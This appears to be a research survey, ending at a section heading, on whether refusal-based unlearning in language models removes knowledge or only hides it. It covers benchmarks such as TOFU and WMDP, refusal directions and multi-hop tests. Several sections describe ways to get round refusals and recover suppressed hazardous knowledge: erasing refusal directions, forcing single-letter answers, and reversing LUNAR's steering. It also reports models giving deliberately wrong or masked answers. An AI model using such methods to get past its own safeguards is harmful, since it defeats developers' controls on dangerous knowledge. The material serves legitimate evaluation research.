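# Does Refusal-Based Unlearning Remove a Capability or Only Suppress Its Direct Expression?

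## What is refusal-based unlearning, and what would count as removal?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained machine-learning model has learned. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the target may be a private person's details, a copyrighted book or knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. In refusal-based unlearning, developers train the model further until it responds to questions about the target with "I don't know" or some other refusal. Whether this removes the knowledge or only stops the model from stating it when asked directly is still disputed, and part of the dispute is about what should count as removal.

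A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Each fact depends on many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can simply find a fact and delete it. Training a new model from scratch on text without the unwanted material would remove it, but this is too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods therefore mostly rely on fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. They usually work with a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, on which its performance should stay the same.

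Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark that many later studies use. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearning task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the rest, called the retain set. Because the authors are fictional, the model can learn about them only from this fine-tuning, and a researcher can use little compute to train a second model on the retain set alone and see how a model behaves when it has never been trained on the others.

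### The refusal objective

Let q be a question from the forget set and r a refusal. Refusal training adjusts the weights to minimise

−log p(r | q)

where p(r | q) is the probability that the model gives to the refusal as a reply to the question, that is, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A refusal with a probability of 1% costs about 4.6 on this scale; at 99% the cost is 0.01. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, define the whole refusal-based family by this formula. The target replies vary little. Maini and colleagues drew each one at random from 100 variants of "I do not know the answer". Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, a benchmark of 200 famous people, had no ready-made forget set, so they let the model write questions about each person and paired every question with one fixed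 "I do not know" reply. They called this rejection tuning.

The refusal objective alone does nothing to keep a model answering other questions, so researchers add a second term to protect the retain set. Usually this is the ordinary training loss, −log p(a | q), on retained questions and their correct answers a, though some researchers instead penalise any drift from the original model's predictions. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the ordinary loss gave little protection. Replies to retained questions deteriorated almost in step with replies to forgotten ones, because the model had begun to refuse both. The retained authors resemble the forgotten ones, and a term that rewards the right answer does not directly penalise refusal. With real people as targets and Llama 3 as the model, the utility score for people outside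 the forget set fell from 0.61 to zero. A retain term that also lowered the probability of refusals kept it at 0.53. Ye and colleagues found a milder effect on the same kind of task, where rejection tuning cut accuracy from 92% to 52% on the forget set and from 92% to 74% on the retain set.

The refusal loss does not include the original answer to a forgotten question. This fits Yuan and colleagues' observation that refusal training has little effect on the probability of the original answers. Their measure averages over the answer's tokens, each conditioned on the correct earlier tokens. Refusal training has to make the opening of the true answer unlikely, because a more probable refusal leaves less probability for everything else, but the loss does not directly target the words that would follow that opening.

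A variant does bring the original answer in. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one not. For unlearning, the refusal r is the preferred reply and the original answer a the rejected one, and the loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log [p(r | q) / p₀(r | q)] − β log [p(a | q) / p₀(a | q)] )

Here p₀ is the model before unlearning, β is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer, so a model can reduce it by making the refusal more likely, the answer less likely, or both. Method names in this literature can mislead. Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable and used the plain refusal loss instead, but still called it "preference optimization". Jin and colleagues also have a method called DPO, but its preferred replies are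 invented facts about the target, so it trains the model to fabricate rather than refuse.

Other unlearning methods act directly on the material to be forgotten, without specifying a new reply. Gradient ascent maximizes the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each step makes the original text less probable. That loss has no upper limit, and after too many steps the model produces gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name (NPO), which uses only the rejected answer from each DPO pair. Its updates shrink once that answer is much less probable than it was in the original model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented an early form of it called CUT. On texts about the dangerous subject,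 fine-tuning pushes the activations at a chosen layer in a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge, while on harmless text it keeps them where they were. Refusal training instead specifies a new reply, and any change to the old answer or to the activations behind it is a by-product.

Some methods do not fit neatly into one family. Ye and colleagues describe counterfactual tuning, which trains a model on a false substitute for each fact. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* presents LUNAR, which moves activations as RMU does, but towards regions that express an inability to answer, so its output looks like that of a refusal-trained model. Quite different changes to the weights can therefore produce the same "I don't know", and a result for one family does not necessarily apply to another.

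### The claim that unlearning removes what refusal hides

In 2024, advocates of unlearning defined it by contrast with refusal. Developers then guarded against misuse mainly by training models to decline harmful requests, but users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. Li and colleagues argued that an unlearned model would be safer because even a successful jailbreak could not extract knowledge the model no longer had. The Center for AI Safety, in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, stated more flatly that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse, whereas unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

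Li and colleagues had evidence for this. The benchmark consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. CUT lowered the biology score of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by only 1.5 points. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations, did little better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original version of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500, though Li and colleagues tried this on just one question from each of two subjects. Later attacks, which Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, brought biology scores back to their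 old level, so the strong claim did not hold.

Despite its name, refusal-based unlearning relies on refusal, the same mechanism used by the safeguard that unlearning was meant to replace.

### Capability, suppression and removal

A capability is something a model's weights enable it to do, whether or not it does it when asked in a particular way. Unlearning suppresses a capability when the model stops showing it in its output but the weights still support it. It removes the capability when the weights support it no better than those of a comparable reference model trained without the forget set.

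Jin and colleagues found that rejection tuning lowered Llama 3's score on direct questions about the target people from 76.4 to 13.4, but lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same people only from 85.9 to 72.7. They suggest that the model may still hold the knowledge but have forgotten how to use it. A simpler reading is that the model had learned to refuse questions, and the fill-in-the-blank sentences were not questions. On either reading, a developer who looked only at the question scores would have greatly overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

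The reference model in the definition of removal comes from an older tradition of data deletion. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", want to reserve the term for that tradition. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R the rest of D. Training involves chance, so training on R gives a distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if applying the procedure to a model trained on D gives the same distribution, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other. Researchers may measure that distance in the weights or in behaviour, but they always compare with retraining on R.

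Refusal training does badly by this standard because a model that never learned something does not usually refuse to talk about it. Yuan and colleagues took a model trained only on TOFU's retained authors and asked it about the others. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed its replies to 74% of the questions as hallucinations, but the replies were plausible enough to reach a ROUGE score of 0.41 against the true answers. A model that always says "I don't know" scores far lower, so it appears to have forgotten more than a model that never learned the material. Yoon and colleagues accordingly classify refusal training as alignment, a way of making a model follow a policy, rather than unlearning.

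Maini and colleagues designed their test with abstaining models in mind. For each forgotten question, they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. They then use a standard statistical test to check whether the ratios from the unlearned model and the retain-only model could come from the same distribution. A model cannot pass by declining to answer, because the test uses these probabilities and not the model's reply. They tried four methods on the smallest forget set, including refusal training, and none passed. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses a retain-only model to approximate the ideal outcome.

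There are serious objections to using retraining as the standard for unlearning. Nobody will retrain a frontier model to check a deletion request. A retrained model may generate falsehoods about the person who asked to be forgotten, and it may still give the right answer because the same fact appears in another document. Many developers only want the model not to answer, so the comparison with a retrained model is irrelevant to them. Yoon and colleagues reply that an objective stays the same even when it is hard to reach, that researchers can name the best available substitute for the retrained model, and that a model which can answer from permitted data should do so. The last reply exposes a tension in earlier usage. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) defined unlearning as both eliminating the influence of the targets and removing the associated capabilities.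 When a fact has several sources, a developer can achieve the first aim without the second by eliminating the influence of one document while leaving the capability intact.

Only part of the retraining standard matters for deciding whether a capability has been removed. Suppose a model had lost its knowledge of an author and had also learned to say "I don't know" when asked about them. It would fail as exact unlearning, because an observer could immediately tell it from a model never trained on that author, but the capability would still be gone. Knowledge that remains behind the refusal counts against a claim of removal, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether any knowledge remains.

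Shankar and colleagues grade unlearning on three levels, from weakest to strongest. In behavioural suppression, ordinary prompts no longer draw out the content, although the weights may still hold it. In representation-level attenuation, the internal traces are weaker but may still allow partial recovery. True forgetting is equivalence to a model trained without the forget set. Suppression keeps out people who type ordinary prompts, attenuation makes recovery harder for people who know the model's design and can try further training, and only true forgetting keeps out someone who has the weights. None of the method families in their review reaches true forgetting. The review centres on gradient-based methods such as gradient ascent and does not assess plain refusal training separately. By their definitions, however, refusal training starts at behavioural suppression, and placing it higher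 requires evidence from inside the model.

### Losing a fact and losing a skill

A model that never read an invented author's birthplace can guess it but cannot work it out. Skills differ from such facts, and Yoon and colleagues discuss them as derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gains from the forget set but that extend beyond the examples in it. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems and must later make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. If a model trained without the solutions would lack that improvement, the unlearned model must lack it too.

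Skills are hard both to cover with refusals and to test for removal. Refusal training teaches a model to decline recognisable subjects, but a skill may apply to problems that share no vocabulary with the training examples. Even a model never trained on the forget set may have learned much of the skill from other material, or may reason its way to the same result, so success on a test problem does not by itself prove that anything from the forget set survives.

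### A running example: the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, a harmless concept, can illustrate the difference. Police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or accuse the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by accusing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both accuse than if they both stay silent. *Fostering Peer Learning through a New Game-Theoretical Approach* (2019) describes mutual accusation as the Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone, and mutual silence as Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

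According to *Villager's dilemma* (2009), the mathematician Albert Tucker gave the game its name and story, but its logic depends on neither. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) notes that the payoffs represent only preferences, so any game with the same order of preferences is the same game. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and each must set a high or a low price for tomorrow. If both charge the high price, each earns 600. If both charge the low price, each earns 300. If only one charges the low price, it earns 900 and its rival earns 100. The low price earns a shop more whatever its rival does (900 rather than 600, or 300 rather than 100), so both choose it and earn 300 when they could have earned 600.

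Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse questions about the prisoner's dilemma. Four queries refer to the dilemma in wording that gets progressively further from its name.

| Query | Example | If the capability is only suppressed | If the capability is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct name | "What is the prisoner's dilemma?" | Refusal | A wrong or invented account, or "I don't know" |
| Paraphrase with the name | "How would you explain the prisoner's dilemma to a friend?" | Refusal, if the training carries over to new wording | The same as for the direct question |
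| Description without the name | "Two suspects, questioned apart, can each stay silent or accuse the other. What will they do, and why might they regret it?" | Either a refusal or a full, correct answer | Only what the model can work out from the description |
| Pricing problem | "Two shops must each set a high or a low price. Given these earnings, what will each charge?" | An answer as good as before the training | An answer no better than a never-trained model's |

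The two queries that name the prisoner's dilemma hardly help distinguish removal from suppression, since a model fails them in either case. The difference shows when a query omits the name. In a simplified picture of suppression, called the refusal gate, a detector blocks or releases an otherwise intact answer. The shop problem gives a detector for the prisoner's dilemma very little to react to because it is a structural query, one that requires the target's logic but neither names nor describes the target.

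Even there, a correct answer proves little without a comparison. Suppose the original model solves 90 out of 100 such pricing problems and a never-trained model solves 60. A refusal-trained model that solves 88 has kept the capability, and one that solves 60 has the score that removal requires. A score of only 30 means that the training has damaged the model's general reasoning or that the refusals have spread to questions about shops, not that the model has forgotten more thoroughly. If the never-trained model also solves 90, the pricing problems cannot distinguish suppression from removal, because the skill never depended on the forget set.

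That last case is a realistic possibility for a textbook idea such as the prisoner's dilemma, which appears in economics, biology and sociology, often through different examples. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) explains it with competitors who fight over customers. If a developer defined the forget set as every text containing the words "prisoner's dilemma", texts that describe the same problem only as a price war would stay in the training data. A model trained without the forget set might not recognise the name but could still predict that two shops will undercut each other. By the retraining standard, an unlearned model that did the same would count as having fully forgotten the forget set.

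## What does refusal training change inside a model?

The refusal objective rewards a refusal on the trained questions and has no term for the knowledge stored in the weights. A small change that detects those questions and redirects the output would satisfy it. To find out whether refusals work this way, researchers have examined the activations of models that refuse. Most of this work studied ordinary chat models trained to decline harmful requests but not put through unlearning, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal-based unlearning.

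### The argument from the objective

The refusal gate makes the argument precise. Suppose training adds a detector g to the original model p₀. The detector gives each question q a number between 0 and 1, and the new model refuses with that probability and otherwise replies as before:

p(y | q) = g(q) · [y = r] + (1 − g(q)) · p₀(y | q)

Here [y = r] is 1 if the reply y is the refusal r and 0 otherwise. If g is 0.99 on the forget questions, the refusal loss on them is at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. If g is 0.01 on the retained questions, the loss on their correct answers rises by the same 0.01. Further training could barely lower the loss, yet the original model would remain intact. The loss therefore cannot be used to tell this model from one that has lost the knowledge and learned to say "I don't know".

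There are good reasons to expect refusal training to add something like a gate, which blocks an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it. Fine-tuning changes the original weights in small steps, and the gradient from the refusal loss shrinks once refusals are likely. A chat model can already decline requests, so training can reuse that ability. The weights that encode a fact targeted for unlearning also help with retained questions, so damaging them tends to raise the retain loss.

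*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found this pattern in small models trained on artificial tasks, where researchers could follow how each ability changed. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capability and usually just added a minimal "wrapper" on top of it. The capability came back within a few steps of further training on a related task. However, none of the tasks was unlearning.

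The argument makes suppression likely but does not prove it. A model with intact knowledge can reach a low loss, but training might not arrive at that model, because the loss penalises neither keeping the knowledge nor losing it. Long or aggressive training may overwrite weights that did not need to change for the model to refuse.

A prompt alone can make a model refuse, so a model can refuse without losing anything. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked with models that handle both images and text. They told a frozen copy of the model that the target information was unavailable, and used its refusals to train a second copy. The frozen copy's weights never changed, and it tended to complete the target answer when a reply already contained part of it. Chen and colleagues therefore had to block the answer's tokens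 during training and add a separate loss to make the answer less likely.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested a method that trains refusals. They combined the refusal loss with a retain term that also discourages refusals, and used WMDP's biology material as the forget set. The resulting model often answered "I don't know" to open questions but still scored well on multiple-choice versions, a pattern they call "masked knowledge". They also gave refusal training to a model that RMU had already unlearned. It refused 63% of the questions at first, but maintained its refusal on only 26% when they asked whether it was really sure it did not know. RMU had already made this model's knowledge much harder to reach, so a model abandoning its refusal after a follow-up question is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

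### A single direction for refusal

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer reads the list and adds its own results to it. This running total is called the residual stream. In simplified form, one layer does the following:

x_new = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token separately. A list of n numbers can be seen as a point in n-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. The dot product of x with a direction of length 1 measures how strongly that pattern is present in x. Many researchers think that models represent concepts, such as the language of a text or its sentiment, as directions.

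Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average activation from the other:

r = mean(x on harmful instructions) − mean(x on harmless instructions)

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the study computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at every layer and at several token positions, then chose the difference, r, that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. Erasing the component along r made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying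 that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction hardly changed other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2%. Scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that includes some topics close to those models refuse to discuss. The gate picture predicts mostly stable scores, but safety training was never meant to remove knowledge. Arditi and colleagues warned that the direction's meaning was unclear and that it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

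A single direction can control refusal even if many parts of the network contribute to it. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that could reproduce the effect of steering (adding a direction to the activations). In four models, these sets contained 36% of the components on average and reproduced at least 88% of the effect. In two of the models, the remaining components could also produce some refusal, so no single part was responsible for all of it.

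### More than one direction

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025 that complicate this account. One group found families of directions that could each control refusal. Another found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of prompt, not all of them related to safety. The categories included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and tasks the model cannot perform. The researchers compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Google's Gemma 2, the similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6,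 but it was close to 0 for some pairs.

Steering along any of the directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced warnings about harm, while others produced responses that expressed confusion or reminded the user that the model was not human.

Erasing directions showed clearer differences between the categories. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the vague, unsupported and similar prompts. Erasing the safety direction alone reversed only 2% to 14% of refusals on a pool of prompts from all the categories, which is hard to reconcile with its strong effect on safety prompts. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87%.

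A possible explanation comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe an activation as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. A small core of features was active in every kind of refusal, and a larger set was active in only one or a few kinds. Different refusal directions could therefore be different mixtures of the same features, which would explain why adding any of them makes a model refuse while erasing one leaves other refusals in place.

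### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

After refusal-based unlearning, a model answers "I don't know", which sounds more like an admission of ignorance than a safety refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares these two kinds of refusal.

They wrote prompts in matched sets of four. A set might ask "How can I find the phone number for …?" about an invented hotel, which the model cannot know about, and a private individual, whose number it should not help to find. The other two prompts, which the model can answer, would ask about a real hotel and a public office. Subtracting the activations on an answerable prompt from those on its refused partner removes most of the effect of topic and wording. They kept only the 213 sets in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts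 and answered the other two.

Three of the six models were ordinary chat models. Developers rarely disclose how a chat model learned to refuse, so Son and colleagues made the other three by training these same models further. They trained knowledge refusals first and safety refusals second. The reverse order considerably reduced the models' general abilities.

The average shift from answering to refusing was similar for both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two shifts were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also report that each shift has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along a common direction, but these values follow geometrically from the cosine similarity, so they are not a separate finding.

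The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was uneven. A simple classifier trained to tell refused from answerable prompts in the safety pairs was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge pairs, but one trained on the knowledge pairs was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety pairs, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged clearly only in the last layers. In those layers, the direction they shared raised the probability of words such as "sorry", while the direction that separated them favoured words about availability at one end and words about law and privacy at the other. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", in which the model first selects refusal and then the reason for it.

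Their knowledge refusals were responses to questions about things that did not exist, so the models had no answer to hide. Refusal-based unlearning instead trains a model to give the same response to questions it can answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) cites an account of knowledge refusals in which a model declines by default, and features that respond to a familiar person or thing switch that default off. If this account is right, training a model to say "I don't know" about a familiar author could work by weakening the signal that the author is familiar, while leaving the model's knowledge of the author intact. This conjecture would need to be tested on models that have been through refusal training.

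### How a refusal feature can produce a wrong answer

A model can also withhold knowledge without saying that it refuses. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported it in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of the company's early results. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

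The first test was whether the statement had changed which answer the model represented as true. A feature that marks correct answers was weaker than before, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one, so the information was still present in the model.

The next experiment tested whether the model selected the right answer and then reversed it at a late stage. In multiple-choice questions, certain attention heads copy the chosen option forward to the point where the model replies. An attention head compares a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier token, and it takes most information from the tokens that match best. If the reversal had come late, these heads would still have focused on the correct option. Instead, they gave both options similar attention and often slightly favoured the wrong one, so the problem arose before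 or during selection.

The cause was an interaction between a refusal feature, which contributes to the query, and features that detect harm, which contribute to the keys. The refusal feature, which Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", is usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Together, these features lowered the attention score by 3.4 standard deviations relative to randomly chosen pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the feature for correct answers.

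Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning it down only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads worked equally well, which supports the explanation. Turning down harm detection on the correct option did not reliably help, although turning it up on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suspect that harm detection is spread over more layers and features than they captured, and they call the results preliminary. The base model, the version before chat and safety training, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements, but the researchers do not know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

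The refusal feature interfered while the model was still selecting an answer. This does not quite fit the simple gate, in which refusal blocks an answer that is already finished. The model still had the knowledge, but anyone who saw only the score of 48.1% could have concluded that it never did.

### How a required letter can prevent a refusal

The multiple-choice format can also have the opposite effect by suppressing refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared WMDP questions in their usual multiple-choice form with open-ended versions, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, two chat models that had not been through unlearning. The models almost never refused a multiple-choice question, even one they usually refused in open-ended form. When given the choices, they answered those usually refused questions correctly about as often as the ones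 they never refused in open-ended form.

Telling Llama to reply with only a letter largely stopped it from refusing multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused in open form. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, the word that typically opens Llama's refusals had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered that to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. In open-ended questions, the refusal signal built up gradually from about layer 11. In multiple-choice questions, the model selected a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal never developed.

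To test whether the two processes compete, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The change was modest and did not appear in Qwen, so the causal evidence comes from Llama alone.

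These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because the WMDP questions came without a statement of harmful intent and the models were different. Together they show that a multiple-choice score depends on how the question interacts with refusal as well as on what the model knows. They may also help explain why rejection-tuned Llama 3 did so much better on fill-in-the-blank sentences than on direct questions, since a fill-in-the-blank sentence, like a multiple-choice question, calls for an immediate answer. Nobody has yet checked this inside a refusal-trained model.

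### Suppressing refusal in unlearned models

If unlearning hides knowledge behind a model's usual refusals, suppressing the refusal direction should bring the knowledge back. A researcher tested this on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn WMDP's biology material by a different method, and described the results on an online forum. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

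The test requires a direction that demonstrably controls refusal in the unlearned model. Only one version, made with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, had such a direction. Suppressing it cut that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the model's biology score stayed at about 34%. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the usual refusal mechanism was not what kept the biology score down, but we can learn little from it about refusal training, because RMU does not train refusals. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an RMU model adds a large random vector to the residual stream when a text concerns the dangerous subject, which makes its output incoherent. Suppressing refusal would not remove that vector. The result also does not show that the knowledge was gone, since another measurement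 on the same version recovered part of it.

LUNAR, which does steer questions about the forgotten material towards refusal, behaved differently. *TULIP* (2026) explains that LUNAR's developers choose the target for this steering from prompts the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about invented things. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* found that LUNAR's change to one model was little more than a shift along a single direction, and that reversing this shift restored the answers.

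Forgetting and refusing can change independently. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes two ways of unlearning the WMDP material by manipulating a refusal direction. One made models refuse harmless instructions, and the other made them stop refusing harmful ones.

The forum study included a version trained to say "I don't know" about one subject, using the same kind of training that Gu and colleagues tested. This version no longer refused any harmful requests, whereas the original model had refused 98% of them, so the researcher could not run the refusal test on it. One possible reason is the retain term, which discourages refusals outside the forget set. Another is the fine-tuning itself, since Arditi and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety training.

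The same version is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the argument from the objective. It scored only about 35% on the biology questions, although Gu and colleagues reported high accuracy after this kind of training. Its MMLU score was 47%, compared with 62% and 65% for the two RMU versions, so part of the loss was probably general damage. A gate would have left both scores much higher.

### What follows for treating refusals as one mechanism

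Different kinds of refusal share some machinery, so steering along one direction can produce many of them, but suppressing one kind may not suppress another. The direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests may have little to do with the "I don't know" that a model gives about an author it was trained to forget. If suppressing that direction does not bring back the author's details, the details may be gone, or a different refusal mechanism may still be active. To tell these apart, a researcher must first confirm that the intervention stops the model from refusing questions about the author. If the refusals stop and the answers are still no better than those of a model never trained on the author, the case for removal is stronger, although something other than refusal could still be blocking the knowledge.

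Training a model to refuse one kind of request can weaken its refusal of another. A model that reliably says "I don't know" about the prisoner's dilemma may have become more likely to help with a dangerous request, and a test that covers only the dilemma would not detect that change.

What triggers the refusal also matters. Training a model to refuse questions that name the prisoner's dilemma might tie the refusal to the name, to the story of the two suspects, or to the pattern of payoffs. Any of these satisfies the training objective as long as the model declines the training questions. If the refusal depends on the name, turning the refusal off will not change the model's answer about the two shops.

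## Can a model that refuses a concept by name still reason with it?

The most direct test would be to train a model to refuse questions about a named concept, then give it structural queries such as the problem of the two shops. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The nearest evidence comes from multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts. If a model has learned to refuse questions about one of those facts, a multi-hop question can show whether it still uses that fact to reach a different answer. Two studies have tried this with training that favours refusals. Most other studies used methods such as gradient ascent or NPO, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusal training.

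### Multi-hop questions after refusal training

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, took their questions from MQuAKE, a dataset that links real-world facts into chains. For example, the facts that Elon Musk is Tesla's CEO and that Musk was born in Pretoria together answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" They selected 523 single facts and used DPO to train two models to prefer "I don't know" when asked about them. They also included ordinary training on retained facts, because the models collapsed without it. They then asked multi-hop questions, most of which depended on one forgotten fact.

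One measure, probing accuracy, is how often the right answer ranks first among the model's predictions, whatever the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 99.2% to 65.4% on direct questions about the forgotten facts but only from 98.1% to 90.3% on the multi-hop questions. Accuracy on multi-hop questions about retained facts also fell by about three points, so part of the smaller drop was unrelated to the forgotten facts. Gradient ascent and NPO, combined with the same training on retained facts, produced a similar gap between direct and multi-hop questions.

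Phi-3.5-mini's probing accuracy on the multi-hop questions, by contrast, rose from 81.4% to 91.1%, but the ROUGE score of its written answers fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The score fell almost as much on multi-hop questions about retained facts, from 0.54 to 0.10, so the refusals had probably spread to multi-hop questions in general. The right answer usually still ranked first, as expected if the capability was suppressed rather than removed.

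These questions are not quite structural queries, because a description such as "Tesla's CEO" for Musk shares its wording with the direct question "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" If training has so little effect on Llama's predictions when the wording overlaps, it will probably have less on a problem with no wording in common. But the training had only partly worked, since Llama still ranked the right answer first for nearly two thirds of the facts it was supposed to refuse. A birthplace is also a single fact, and the way a model stores it may be a poor guide to a concept such as the prisoner's dilemma.

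In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) built two-hop and three-hop chains from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. One type of chain links a film to its director and then to a country. They trained models only on direct questions and kept paraphrases, reversed questions and chains for testing. Of the methods they compared, a version of DPO comes closest to refusal training. It lowered Llama-3-8B's ROUGE score by 60% on direct questions (from 0.93 to 0.37) and by 30% on multi-hop questions (from 0.89 to 0.62).

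Mistral-7B showed no such gap, and lost about three quarters of its score on both. It scored only 0.42 on multi-hop questions before unlearning, so many of those answers were already wrong. After DPO training, Mistral refused about half the time and Llama only 11% of the time, so Llama replaced most of its lost answers with something other than a recognisable refusal.

A low multi-hop score does not prove that the knowledge was removed either. Dahal and colleagues also tested in-context unlearning, which uses instructions in the prompt and does not change the weights. It reduced Llama's multi-hop score from 0.89 to 0.05, largely because the model refused 72% of the time, and it reduced the score on retained facts from 0.73 to 0.27.

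Choi and colleagues' own remedy, MUNCH, also suppresses answers without removing the underlying knowledge. It splits a multi-hop question into single questions and has the original model answer them. If the unlearned model assigns any of those answers too low a probability, MUNCH replies "I don't know". This lowered the DPO-trained Llama's multi-hop accuracy from 90.3% to 6.7%, even though the system still contained the complete original model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that MUNCH does not erase anything from the weights.

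Dahal and colleagues' method, NEDS, extends NPO and trains the model to preserve neighbouring facts. It reduced Llama's multi-hop score to zero without producing any refusals. That is lower than we would expect from removal, because a model that had never learned the facts would still guess some of the countries correctly.

### Other routes to a forgotten fact

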